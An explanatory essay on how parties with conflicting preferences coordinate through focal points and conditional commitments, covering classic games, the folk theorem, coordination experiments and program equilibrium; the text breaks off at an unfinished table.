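# How agents with different values coordinate through focal commitments

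## When several agreements would work and the parties prefer different ones

People, firms and states that want different things can often all gain by acting on one plan, but they can struggle to choose one when several would work. For example, two neighbours might share a muddy driveway. One wants gravel because it is cheap, and the other wants asphalt because it lasts. Each would prefer the other's choice to the mud, but the driveway stays muddy until they agree. Trade treaties and technical standards stall in the same way when every party wants an agreement but each prefers a different one.

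Coordination through focal commitments is one proposed solution. Each party binds itself to a plan on condition that the others bind themselves too, and all of them pick the same plan because each expects the others to pick it. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from decision theory, which concerns how a single agent ought to choose. Game theorists start by describing who the players are, what each can do, and how much each outcome is worth to each player. That description is the *base game*, and the numbers for how much outcomes are worth are the *payoffs*. Payoffs can represent anything a player values, not just money or selfish pleasure, so someone who cares only about saving whales has payoffs too and can have the same trouble reaching an agreement.

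### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

The most famous base game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) credits the story that goes with it to Albert Tucker. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess against the other. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with one's partner, and confessing counts as defecting. With Alice choosing the row, Bob choosing the column and Alice's payoff written first, the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this:

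| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives her one more point whatever he does, so defection *dominates* cooperation. The same holds for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

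Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If Alice alone switches to cooperating, her payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Switching together from defection to cooperation would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no such improvement remains. The players end up at mutual defection, the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal.

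Alice can guarantee herself a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, and Bob can hold her to 1 by defecting too. So 1 is her *security level*, the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. No agreement that gives her less than 1 can last, because she does better by ignoring it.

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

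| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a Stag Hunt, Alice does best to hunt stag if Bob does, so both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium. Both hunting hare is another. She should choose stag only if she thinks the chance that Bob will join her is above three in four. If she has no idea what he will do and treats his two options as equally likely, she expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so she hunts hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant* for that reason. Talking beforehand ought to settle a Stag Hunt, since both hunters want the same thing and need only reassurance. Talk does little in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because Bob would defect whether or not he meant to keep his word.

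### The pub game

Neither game includes a disagreement like the neighbours' quarrel over gravel and asphalt. Stag hunters agree on which equilibrium is best. When the parties disagree, textbooks use a game called Battle of the Sexes. Abram Demski retells it with two friends and two pubs in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. Alice prefers the Xavier and Bob prefers the Yggdrasil, and each values their favourite twice as much as the other pub. Both value either pub ten times as much when they are there together as when they are there alone.

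| | Bob at the Xavier | Bob at the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice at the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice at the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Meeting at either pub is a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. The friends have two good outcomes and no shared reason to pick one over the other, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interest leads the players away from a good outcome. Working out which of several equilibria the players will reach is the problem of *equilibrium selection*.

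One can put a price on leaving the problem unsolved. The pub game has a third equilibrium, in which both friends choose at random. It is the only one of the three that treats them alike, which makes it a natural benchmark for two people with nothing to go on. Let *p* be the probability that Alice goes to the Xavier and *q* the probability that Bob does. Alice is willing to randomise only if both pubs promise her the same expected payoff:

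20*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 1*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 8/27.

Bob is willing to randomise only if

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 19/27.

So each friend goes to their own favourite about 70% of the time. They meet with probability 2 × (19 × 8)/27² = 304/729, or about 42%. On roughly half of all evenings each sits alone in their own favourite, and on the remaining 9% each sits alone in the other's. Each friend's expected payoff is 22/3, about 7.3, which is less than the 10 they would get from meeting at the pub they like less.

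This is also the security level. Alice could guarantee herself an average of 22/3 by going to the Xavier one time in three, even if Bob were trying to minimize her payoff. So two friends who want to be together but have no way to settle where do no better on average than if each were trying to minimize the other's payoff.

A commitment would help. Suppose Alice messages Bob that she is on her way to the Xavier and then switches off her phone. This commits her to going, and Bob follows because he would rather have 10 than 2. Anything that fixes a player's future action like this, whether a contract, a delegate or a computer program, is a *commitment device*. But if Bob commits to the place he prefers at the same moment, the two friends will go to different places and each will spend the evening alone.

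### How a Prisoner's Dilemma turns into a choice of agreements

Demski argues more broadly that situations people describe as Prisoner's Dilemmas usually have the structure of the pub game, because real dilemmas seldom occur in isolation. The same players may meet again, gossip about a cheat may reach the next partner, or the players may be able to sign contracts that a court will enforce. They may also know a good deal about how the other thinks, up to the extreme case of programs that read each other's source code. Any one of these changes the game by letting players make their cooperation conditional.

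Repetition shows most clearly how this works. In a repeated game a player chooses a rule for responding to everything that has happened so far, and that is a much richer choice than "cooperate" or "defect". Skyrms works through the smallest possible version, with only two rules on offer. *Always Defect* needs no explanation. *Trigger* cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the players expect 2.5 rounds in all. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above (Skyrms adds one point to every cell, which changes nothing), the totals come out as follows:

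| | Bob plays Trigger | Bob plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays Trigger** | 5, 5 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| **Alice plays Always Defect** | 4.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Trigger is now the best reply to Trigger, since it earns 5 rather than 4.5, but Always Defect is still the best reply to Always Defect. This makes the game a Stag Hunt. Repetition has made cooperation, which was irrational before, rational for players who trust each other, but it doesn't create that trust. In this example, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either rule should still choose Always Defect, which has an expected payoff of 3.5, compared with 3.25 for Trigger.

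Limiting players to two rules is a drastic simplification, though. When they can use any rule, there are far more equilibria. The general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It covers every pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by mixing the base game's outcomes in some proportion over time and that gives each player more than their security level. If the players care enough about the future, each such pair is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, established a version for players who value later payoffs less than earlier ones, provided they are patient enough.

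The players settle on a schedule of moves that produces the payoffs in question. If anyone departs from it, the others hold that player down to the security level from then on, a threat known as a grim trigger. Departing brings a one-time gain but lowers the player's payoff in every later round, so a patient player loses more than they gain.

The schedule doesn't have to be fair for this reasoning to hold. Demski gives the example of an Alice who cooperates only two thirds of the time, demands that Bob always cooperate, and threatens to defect for good if he ever stops. She averages 2⅓ and he averages 1⅓. Bob has good reason to resent this, but he still does better by going along with it, because the alternative is 1. He needs more patience than he would if both always cooperated. If Alice defects every third round on a fixed schedule, Bob is most tempted to break off in the round just before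 her next defection, and he keeps going only if the chance of another round is above about 0.83. If both always cooperated, 0.5 would be enough.

Bob can make the mirror-image demand. If both play by Alice's terms, she averages 2⅓ and Bob averages 1⅓. Bob's terms reverse those payoffs. If each tries to enforce their own terms, both triggers go off and they defect forever, getting 1 each. Apart from the less extreme payoffs, this is the pub game again. There are worse equilibria too. In one that Demski describes, both players almost never cooperate, each afraid that the other will stop altogether, but they still do better than they would by making incompatible demands.

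In the symmetric table, sensible players may settle on cooperating every time, for 2 each, as the fair solution. Demski argues that real situations are rarely so symmetric, and that what counts as an equal split is then part of the dispute. Resolving to accept every Pareto improvement on offer does not help much. Alice's lopsided terms are a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, so Bob would accept them. Moving from those terms to 2 each would not be a Pareto improvement, because Alice would lose by it. A player who accepts anything better than the status quo will therefore take some very poor deals, though holding out for a better deal risks getting none.

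The political scientist James Fearon had already made a closely related argument about states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Scholars of international relations were debating whether arms control or trade looked more like a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game. Fearon thought the question was misconceived because states have to agree on a treaty before they can enforce it, so nearly every case of cooperation contains a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. In a bargaining problem, as he uses the term, following John Nash and Thomas Schelling, all parties prefer any of several self-enforcing agreements to no agreement, but they rank those agreements differently.

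Fearon's model also yields a result that Demski's argument lacks. Two states choose between two treaties. A treaty at point *z* on a line from 0 to 1 is worth *z* to one state and 1 − *z* to the other, and the two candidates lie at *x* and *y*, with *x* the larger. Each state holds out for its favourite until one gives in, and after that they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the treaty. While they hold out, the lack of a treaty costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂ per unit of time. Both discount the future at a rate *r*, which is close to zero for very patient states. Unless one side gives way at the very start, the expected wait for an agreement is

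(*x* − *y*) / ( *r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)] ).

With treaties at 0.6 and 0.4 and costs of 0.5 on each side, this comes to about 0.11/*r*, which is a little over a year if the states discount at 10% a year and about eleven years at 1%. Patience makes a treaty enforceable, but it also gives each state reason to hold out longer for the treaty it prefers. Fearon allows the states only two possible deals and admits that real negotiators can usually split things more finely, so the formula doesn't predict how long real negotiations will last. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a long shared future is enough to produce cooperation.

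### Where a Prisoner's Dilemma remains

Demski's claim is about "most" cases, so it allows exceptions. A game remains a real Prisoner's Dilemma when the players meet only once, cannot communicate or see how the other will decide, and have nobody to enforce promises or punish cheating afterwards. Even some repetition may not be enough to change this. In Skyrms's example, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma if the chance of another round is below one half.

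A reader of the essay raised a more theoretical objection. If both players know which round will be the last, they defect in it, as in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Since people die, the reader argued, every human game has a last possible round, and the folk theorem for endless games does not apply. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite but unknown, for instance when each round has a fixed chance of being the last. When the number is known but very large, cooperation is still *nearly* an equilibrium, because a player who deviates gains very little relative to the total payoff. The reader accepted the correction.

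Kosoy's fixed chance does not strictly answer the point about death, because it sets no upper limit on the length of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that point better. A shopkeeper and a customer can be certain that they will make fewer than a trillion transactions, but the backward reasoning can start only if they agree on the particular transaction at which the future stops being worth protecting, and each knows that the other has worked it out. No one is in that position. People also behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

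Groups are a harder case than pairs. The folk theorem covers games with many players, but proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that people will reach it or stay there after someone deviates. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* argues that the theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. If that is right, choosing among the possible agreements is less likely to be the only problem for a village or an industry than for a pair.

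Another reader tried the claim on examples, taking five cases from a standard list of Prisoner's Dilemmas and asking which game fitted each best.

| Case | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|
| Climate negotiations | Pub game: each wording of a deal shifts effort between countries |
| Personal relationships | Pub game |
| Cold War arms race | Pub game: the powers had to settle whose arsenals and which weapons to limit |
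| Doping in sport | Prisoner's Dilemma for the single athlete; pub game for those who negotiate the testing rules |
| Advertising by rival firms | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The reader first thought of giving doping half a point, then counted it in Demski's favour, for a score of four out of five. That score is unreliable because it is one person's judgement on a handful of cases, with no data behind it. In the advertising case, rival firms meet repeatedly and might both save money by advertising less, but they have no means of agreeing to do so because competition law generally forbids them to discuss it. In the doping case, the athlete's dilemma remains until someone sets up tests and bans. The argument over which inhalers and medical exemptions to allow is a bargaining problem among people who all want the tests.

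Demski argues that the repeated game is a different game, not just "a Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated", because it has different strategies and equilibria. The label matters because it affects which problem people try to solve. People who believe they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma look for ways to restrain self-interest, while those who believe they are in the pub game look for a way to choose between workable agreements.

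### What a focal commitment device is meant to do

The folk theorem establishes that many agreements would hold, but it doesn't determine which one the parties will choose. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, proposes that human fairness norms evolved to select one efficient equilibrium from infinitely many. Parties who don't share such a norm need another way to choose an agreement.

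Suppose Alice and Bob face the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and a notary solves the problem of enforcement by offering them a binding paper. Whoever signs it will cooperate if the other has signed the same paper, and will defect otherwise. This is a *conditional commitment*, one whose content depends on what the other players have committed to, and "defect otherwise" is its *fallback*. If Bob has signed, Alice gets 2 by signing and at most 1 by not signing. If he hasn't, signing leaves her no worse off, because she would have defected anyway.

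But the notary could just as easily draw up a paper under which Alice cooperates two thirds of the time and Bob always does, and another with the roles reversed. If Alice signs one version and Bob signs another, both fall back and get 1. They have to sign the same version, possibly without communicating, even though they prefer different ones. They can use a *focal point*, Schelling's idea of an option that players choose because each expects the others to find it the obvious one.

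A *focal commitment device* is a conditional commitment device that the parties adopt because each expects the others to adopt it. It might be a program that reads the other side's program, or a promise to follow a third party's advice as long as everyone else does. The condition protects each party from being the only one to cooperate, and the shared expectation leads them to choose the same device. Alice and Bob can go on wanting different things, and Bob may still think the other version would have been fairer.

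## Focal points, and what happens to them when interests conflict

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), partly through puzzles he gave to students. In the best known, two strangers have to meet in New York City but can't communicate beforehand to agree on a place or time. Any place and time would work if both chose it, so the game has a huge number of Nash equilibria. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Grand Central was a traditional meeting place, so each student could expect a stranger to think of it too.

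An option like this is *salient*, meaning that it stands out and each player can expect it to stand out for the other. Often only a *label* distinguishes it, such as a name, a colour or a position that has no bearing on the payoffs. Schelling thought that finding the right option "may depend on imagination more than on logic". Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead looked for a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Schelling replied that any such theory would sustain itself once everyone accepted it. The theory would then be another focal point, and a rival theory would have worked equally well if everyone had accepted that instead.

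Schelling extended the idea to what he called *tacit bargaining*, where players have conflicting interests, as in the pub game, and cannot communicate. In one puzzle, two people each claim a share of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims add up to $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, and the equal split stands out because of its payoffs.

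He thought that labels could settle such games too. He wrote that beggars "cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". If a rational player gains much more by coordinating than they lose by giving way, they should accept the smaller share when the cue points to it. In the pub game, Alice should put up with the Yggdrasil whenever something obvious to both friends points there.

Tacit bargaining matters even to parties who can talk. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) summarise Schelling's reason in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*. If a negotiation has a deadline and both sides make the same kinds of moves at the same times, each side must act in the last round without hearing the other's answer. If both know how that round would end, neither will accept less beforehand than it would get in that round.

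Labels work well in *pure coordination games*, where every equilibrium gives every player the same payoff. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) ran controlled versions of Schelling's puzzles for money. They compared what people choose when nothing depends on it with what they choose when they want to match a partner. The American Economic Association describes two of the tasks, naming a year and naming an English city. Many people asked only for the first answer that came to mind gave their birth year or home town. Those answers are unlikely to match a stranger's, and people who had to match one did not simply give the answer most obvious to themselves.

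### How players find the obvious option

Theorists disagree about the reasoning that leads two people to the same place. According to *level-k* theorists, a level-0 player picks whatever appeals, without considering anyone else. A level-1 player assumes the partner is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 partner, and so on. If a level-0 visitor to New York would go to Grand Central, a level-1 player goes there to meet the visitor, and a level-2 player goes there to meet the level-1 player. Mehta and colleagues have terms for what attracts players at levels 0 and 1. An option has *primary salience* if people tend to pick it when nothing depends on the choice, and *secondary salience* if people expect others to pick it.

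Michael Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi's *variable frame theory* concerns how players describe their options to themselves. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2008), in *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices*, explain it with a game in which two players each choose from four white balls and one red ball. They get 100 each if they choose the same white ball, 80 each if they both choose the red one, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing red has the lowest payoff of the five equilibria. But the players cannot tell the white balls apart, so each can only decide on "a white ball" and then take one at random.

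| | Bob chooses the red ball | Bob chooses a white ball |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice chooses the red ball** | 80, 80 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice chooses a white ball** | 0, 0 | 25, 25 |

Two players who both choose white will match one time in four, so their expected payoff is 25. Red is the better of the two equilibria in this table, and would remain so as long as its prize stayed above 25.

In *team reasoning*, an idea associated with Bacharach and Robert Sugden, a player asks what "we" should do, looks for a rule that would benefit both players if both followed it, and then does their own part. The player doesn't start by predicting what the partner will do. With the five balls, an obvious rule is to choose the odd one out, which is the red ball. Level-k players could also choose the red ball, but only if they think people who choose without thinking are drawn to it.

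The theories predict different choices when the odd option is not the popular one. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested such cases in 2010, giving Dutch participants a list of four capital cities and Mannheim. When participants guessed what someone else had picked, 17% chose Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they tried to match a partner, as team reasoning would suggest. Among English participants, whose list had Calais and four capitals, including Paris, 51% chose Paris when guessing and 61% when trying to match. Bardsley and colleagues took this as evidence of skill, because each group had found a method that most of its members shared.

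Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, are less optimistic about people's use of focal points. They gave students in San Diego three cards, two with American presidents and one with a Chinese city, and paid them $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. The students shuffled the cards first so that the order could not serve as a cue. Other students could earn $5 by agreeing with a partner on which card was different from the rest.

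| Cards | Chose the city when trying to match | Chose the city as the different one |
|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% of 75 | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% of 58 | 92% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% of 89 | 80% |

When the cards were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, students matched no more often than if they had chosen at random. Almost everyone could tell which card was different when asked, but because the names were famous, students seem to have considered which was most popular, which is a poor way to coordinate when all three are famous. So an option can be obviously unique and still not be focal, because players must also expect each other to choose based on uniqueness.

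### When a small difference in payoffs undoes a label

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked participants to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building. When meeting at either building paid both players 100, 90% of 60 participants chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two players would meet 82% of the time. In other versions, each player did slightly better at a different building, getting 101 or 110 at one and 100 at the other. The paper's abstract reports that labels lose much of their effect even when the difference in payoffs is minute. According to Isoni and colleagues, a difference of as little as 2% pushed coordination in some of these games below the level expected from random choice.

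The skyscraper game was hypothetical. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich instructed participants to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student (*Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*). On its own, the game would be weak evidence about what people do when something is at stake, but Isoni and colleagues found a similar drop with real money.

Crawford and colleagues explain the failures by level-k reasoning. They assume that a level-0 player leans towards the option with the better payoff for that player and uses labels only to break ties. Suppose Alice gets 101 at the Sears Tower and 100 at the AT&T Building, Bob's payoffs are the reverse, and level-0 players choose their own favourite 60% of the time. A level-1 Alice expects to find Bob at the AT&T Building with probability 0.6. Her expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 = 60 there and 0.4 × 101 = 40.4 at the Sears Tower,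 so she goes to the AT&T Building. A level-1 Bob reasons the same way and goes to the Sears Tower, so they miss each other. At level 2, each expects the other to choose as a level-1 player would, so each goes to their own favourite and they miss again.

Two players at the same level never meet in this game. If a share *ρ* of all players choose their own favourite, two randomly chosen players meet with probability 2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*), which is at most one half. When the difference in payoffs is larger, two level-1 players fail to meet because both insist on their own favourite, instead of because both give way. For example, if the favourite is worth 16 and the alternative 5, a level-1 Alice expects 6.4 from her favourite and 3 from Bob's, so she chooses her own.

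This explanation depends heavily on the assumption that level-0 players use labels only to break ties. If many of them still chose the Sears Tower because it is famous, higher-level players would choose it too when the payoffs were nearly equal, and the players would still coordinate.

The level-k account also fails in a simple case. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Marco Faillo and others in which players had to choose the same one of three options. The first was worth 10 to one player and 9 to the other, and the second reversed those values. When the third was worth 9 to each, 69% chose it, although level-k reasoning implies that nobody above level 0 should. When the third was worth 9 and 8, only 5.6% chose it, as level-k reasoning predicts. Both versions have a conflict of interest and an option unlike the other two, but only in the first version is that option worth the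 same to both players. This fits Schelling's $50 result and suggests that a conflict of interest weakens arbitrary labels as focal points more than it weakens equality.

### Bargaining over discs

The four economists who wrote the 2019 paper had designed a different test in 2013. Players claimed valuable discs on a table, and to coordinate they had to claim different discs rather than name the same thing. The cue was a relation between a player and a disc, such as which player a disc was closer to. These cues significantly improved coordination, although conflicts of interest still reduced it.

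For the 2019 paper, Isoni and colleagues recruited 118 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student played thirty games with the same anonymous partner and saw no results until the end, when the computer picked one game for payment. Each game had two discs for the players to claim. Players earned the value of what they claimed unless both claimed the same disc, in which case neither earned anything. In half the games one disc lay nearer to each player, and in the others both discs were equally far from both players.

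The researchers then worked out how often each student would have succeeded against everyone who had faced the matching side of the same game:

| What the discs were worth | Success with a nearer disc | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| £10 each, to both players | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| One worth £10 and one £11, to both players | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| One worth £5 and one £16, to both players | 0.52 | 0.47 |
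| £10 and £11, each player knowing only their own values | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| £5 and £16, each player knowing only their own values | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| £10 and £11, neither player knowing which was which | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| £5 and £16, neither player knowing which was which | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The £10 and £11 game is a hard test for Schelling's view because it easily meets his condition. The player disfavoured by the cue has to give up only £1 to secure £10. Even so, the £1 difference reduced success from 0.80 to 0.58, and the average payoff was £5.89, well below the £10 that the disfavoured player would get if both players reliably took the nearer disc. The £5 and £16 game is less damaging to his view because the disfavoured player would get £5 by following the cue, slightly less than the £5.32 that players averaged without reliably following it.

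The cue influenced players more than the success rates suggest. In the £10 and £11 game, 73% of those who claimed a single disc took the nearer one, compared with 91% when there was no conflict. If 60% of players follow a cue and 40% go against it, the success rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, so even a marked tendency to follow the cue improves coordination little until a large majority share it. Players were also too generous, as level-k theorists predict when payoffs differ only slightly. Only 42% of single-disc claims were for the £11 disc, compared with 54% for the £16 disc in the other game.

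Isoni and colleagues suppose that each player reasons towards a focal point with probability *φ* and otherwise uses level-k reasoning, and that *φ* falls as the conflict grows. Two focal-point reasoners always coordinate, a mixed pair coordinates half the time, and two level-k reasoners coordinate at most half the time. If two level-k reasoners coordinate exactly half the time, the overall success rate is (1 + *φ*²)/2. A success rate of 0.58 then implies a *φ* of 0.4, and 0.52 implies 0.2. These values are rough, since the model leaves out mistakes and real players sometimes failed to coordinate even without a conflict.

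Cues helped a little here, whereas players in some of the skyscraper-style games did worse than chance. One plausible reason is that "each takes the nearer one" specifies who gets what, while the fame of the Sears Tower gives neither player a claim to the larger payoff. Other experiments in which labels helped despite conflicting interests also used facts about the players, such as their gender or which of them the instructions described as moving first. But the discs also changed the task from matching to dividing, and players could leave some of the value unclaimed, so these comparisons alone don't show which difference mattered.

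Hiding the partner's values did not help, although the researchers had expected players to rely more on the cue when they couldn't see that their interests conflicted. In the £5 and £16 version, 82% of single-disc claims were for the disc worth more to the claimant, although two players who both follow that rule succeed only half the time. When neither player knew any exact values, the game was logically the same as one with equal prizes, yet success was still only 0.62 to 0.64. Isoni and colleagues speculate after the fact that knowing one player might come out ahead is enough to weaken the sense of being a "we", or that more complicated games push people back to best-reply reasoning. In an unpublished study that fits the first suggestion, Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski examined players' reasoning directly and found more team reasoning in pure coordination games and more level-k reasoning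 where interests conflicted.

### A focal point that is not an equilibrium

The focal points discussed so far have all been equilibria, but Bosch-Domènech and Vriend showed that an outcome can help players coordinate even if it is not an equilibrium. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in a large square, and it is raining. The fountain in the middle is the obvious place, but if one of them is going to stand there, the other would do better to wait in a bar with a view of it. Meeting at the fountain is therefore not an equilibrium, but the fountain still helps them find each other by narrowing the choice to bars that overlook it.

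Their experiment in Barcelona had 26 sessions of 18 students each. One player chose a row and the other a column in a grid where thirty cells paid each player 100 and the rest paid nothing. The researchers removed labels and anything else that might distinguish the thirty cells. In most sessions they then lowered the prize in one cell to 46, 87 or 99. That cell stood out, but it was no longer an equilibrium, because either player could get 100 by switching if the other didn't. If both switched, they got nothing. The students played once without learning the result, then played 50 more rounds with randomly changing partners, seeing only their own payoff after each round.

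| Prize in the altered cell | Expected payoff in the single game | Expected payoff in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no cell stands out) | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| 46 | 16.9 | 32.4 |
| 87 | 16.5 | 55.2 |
| 99 | 29.1 | 63.5 |

Players choosing at random would have earned about 13. The altered cell made little difference in the single game, and much of the 29.1 average came from one session that averaged 77. Without that session, the average would be about 19.5. Most of the improvement came with practice. When the prize in the altered cell was 99, players had little to gain by moving to another cell and often met there. When the prize was 46, they used the altered cell mainly as a reference point, and one side tended to stay in its row or column while the other moved to a cell worth 100.

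Bosch-Domènech and Vriend suggest that a law could work in the same way. If a public project needs contributions from only some people, a law requiring everyone to contribute does not describe an equilibrium, because people can safely hold back once there is enough. The law may still draw people away from the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The experiment supports this only partly, because both players got 100 whichever of them moved, whereas everyone in the public project would prefer to be among those who hold back.

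### Parties who share little culture

People who grew up in the same place share many expectations about what others will find obvious. Myerson treats these shared expectations as a part of culture that directs attention to an equilibrium without changing what people want. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day and play a Stag Hunt, with friendliness in place of the stag and aggression in place of the hare. Two friendly people get 50 each, two aggressive people get 20 each, and a friendly person who meets an aggressive one gets 0. Everybody expects friendliness on one island and aggression on the other. The islanders have the same preferences and are equally rational, but a person on the aggressive island who tries being friendly alone gets 0 instead of 20.

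Shared expectations can also coordinate people whose interests are directly opposed. In another of Myerson's examples, two people can each claim an asset worth 99, and if both claim it they fight and lose 1 each. If both understand that it belongs to the first person, the second does best to leave it alone, however much they want it. This requires only that they have the same idea of whose it is, even if they share no goal and don't care about justice. The example is a model, not an experiment, but it suggests one reason why labels have weak effects in the laboratory. People have a history of following ownership rules, but a student who sees two discs on a screen has no experience of others giving way to the nearer claimant.

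Agents with a common goal can still fail to coordinate if one of them lacks a description that singles out an option. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing among the five balls and Bob is colour-blind, so all five look alike to him. They want the same thing, but if Bob picks at random they match only one time in five, whatever Alice does. She can rely on the red ball only if he can see that it is different and knows that she can see it too.

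Parties with different backgrounds therefore need features that are visible in the situation itself. Payoffs can be such features, as the odd cell in Barcelona and the equal option in Faillo's experiment stood out by their payoffs alone. But payoffs work only if both parties know them and describe them the same way, and adding other cues can make coordination harder. If one option is red and another is square, players may disagree about which is the odd one. In some of the disc games, both players earned more by taking the farther disc, so their interests agreed but nearness made the wrong disc stand out. With prizes of £10 and £11, this cut success from 0.66 to 0.56. Familiarity did not help in San Diego either, where students coordinated better on a list with Buchanan and Pierce than on one with Lincoln and Washington.

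## Conditional commitments and program equilibrium

Two shops each advertise the same product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. This example, from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), shows why conditional promises are hard to define.

Conditional promises can fit more than one outcome, or none. If Alice and Bob face the Prisoner's Dilemma and each promises to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. If Alice promises to match Bob and Bob promises to do the opposite of Alice, no outcome fits both promises.

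These promises go wrong because each depends on what the other party does, which in turn depends on the first promise. In 1971 Nigel Howard tried to break this circle with a hierarchy of rules. Players choose actions at the lowest level, and at each higher level they choose responses to the rules one level down. His model was complex and found few applications. Kalai and colleagues' simpler solution lets a commitment respond only to the other party's commitment, not to the action that results from it. Each ad must then give one definite price for every ad the competitor might print. Suppose each shop posts a price of $500 and promises to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's ad. Both then sell at $450 without contradiction.

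A commitment that works well for the parties may be bad for everyone else. If each shop promises to match the other's price, a shop that cuts its price wins no customers, because the other matches the cut immediately. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such clauses make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

### The program game

Computer programs make this kind of commitment exact, because a program's text is fixed before it runs and other programs can read it. In a *program game*, all players submit programs at the same time. Each program reads the others and then chooses an action in the base game. With two players, let *p*₁(*p*₂) be the action that Alice's program *p*₁ chooses after reading Bob's program *p*₂. Her payoff in the program game is

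*U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*₁( *p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁) ),

where *u*₁ is her payoff in the base game. Bob's payoff has the same form. If the programs choose probabilities instead of actions, these are expected payoffs. Every program must reach a decision whatever it reads, which rules out the circular promises.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. A pair (*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) is a program equilibrium if *U*₁(*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂\*) for every program *p*₁ that Alice could submit, and the same holds for Bob.

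Tennenholtz introduced the term in his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*. He started from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program has the same text and defects otherwise, so it works like the notary's paper that Alice and Bob could sign.

If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each copy finds that the texts match and cooperates, so both players get 2. If Alice submits any other program, the texts differ and Bob's program defects, so she gets at most 1. The same is true for Bob, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which both cooperate.

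The table compares this program with the two simplest alternatives.

| | Bob: same-text program | Bob: always cooperate | Bob: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
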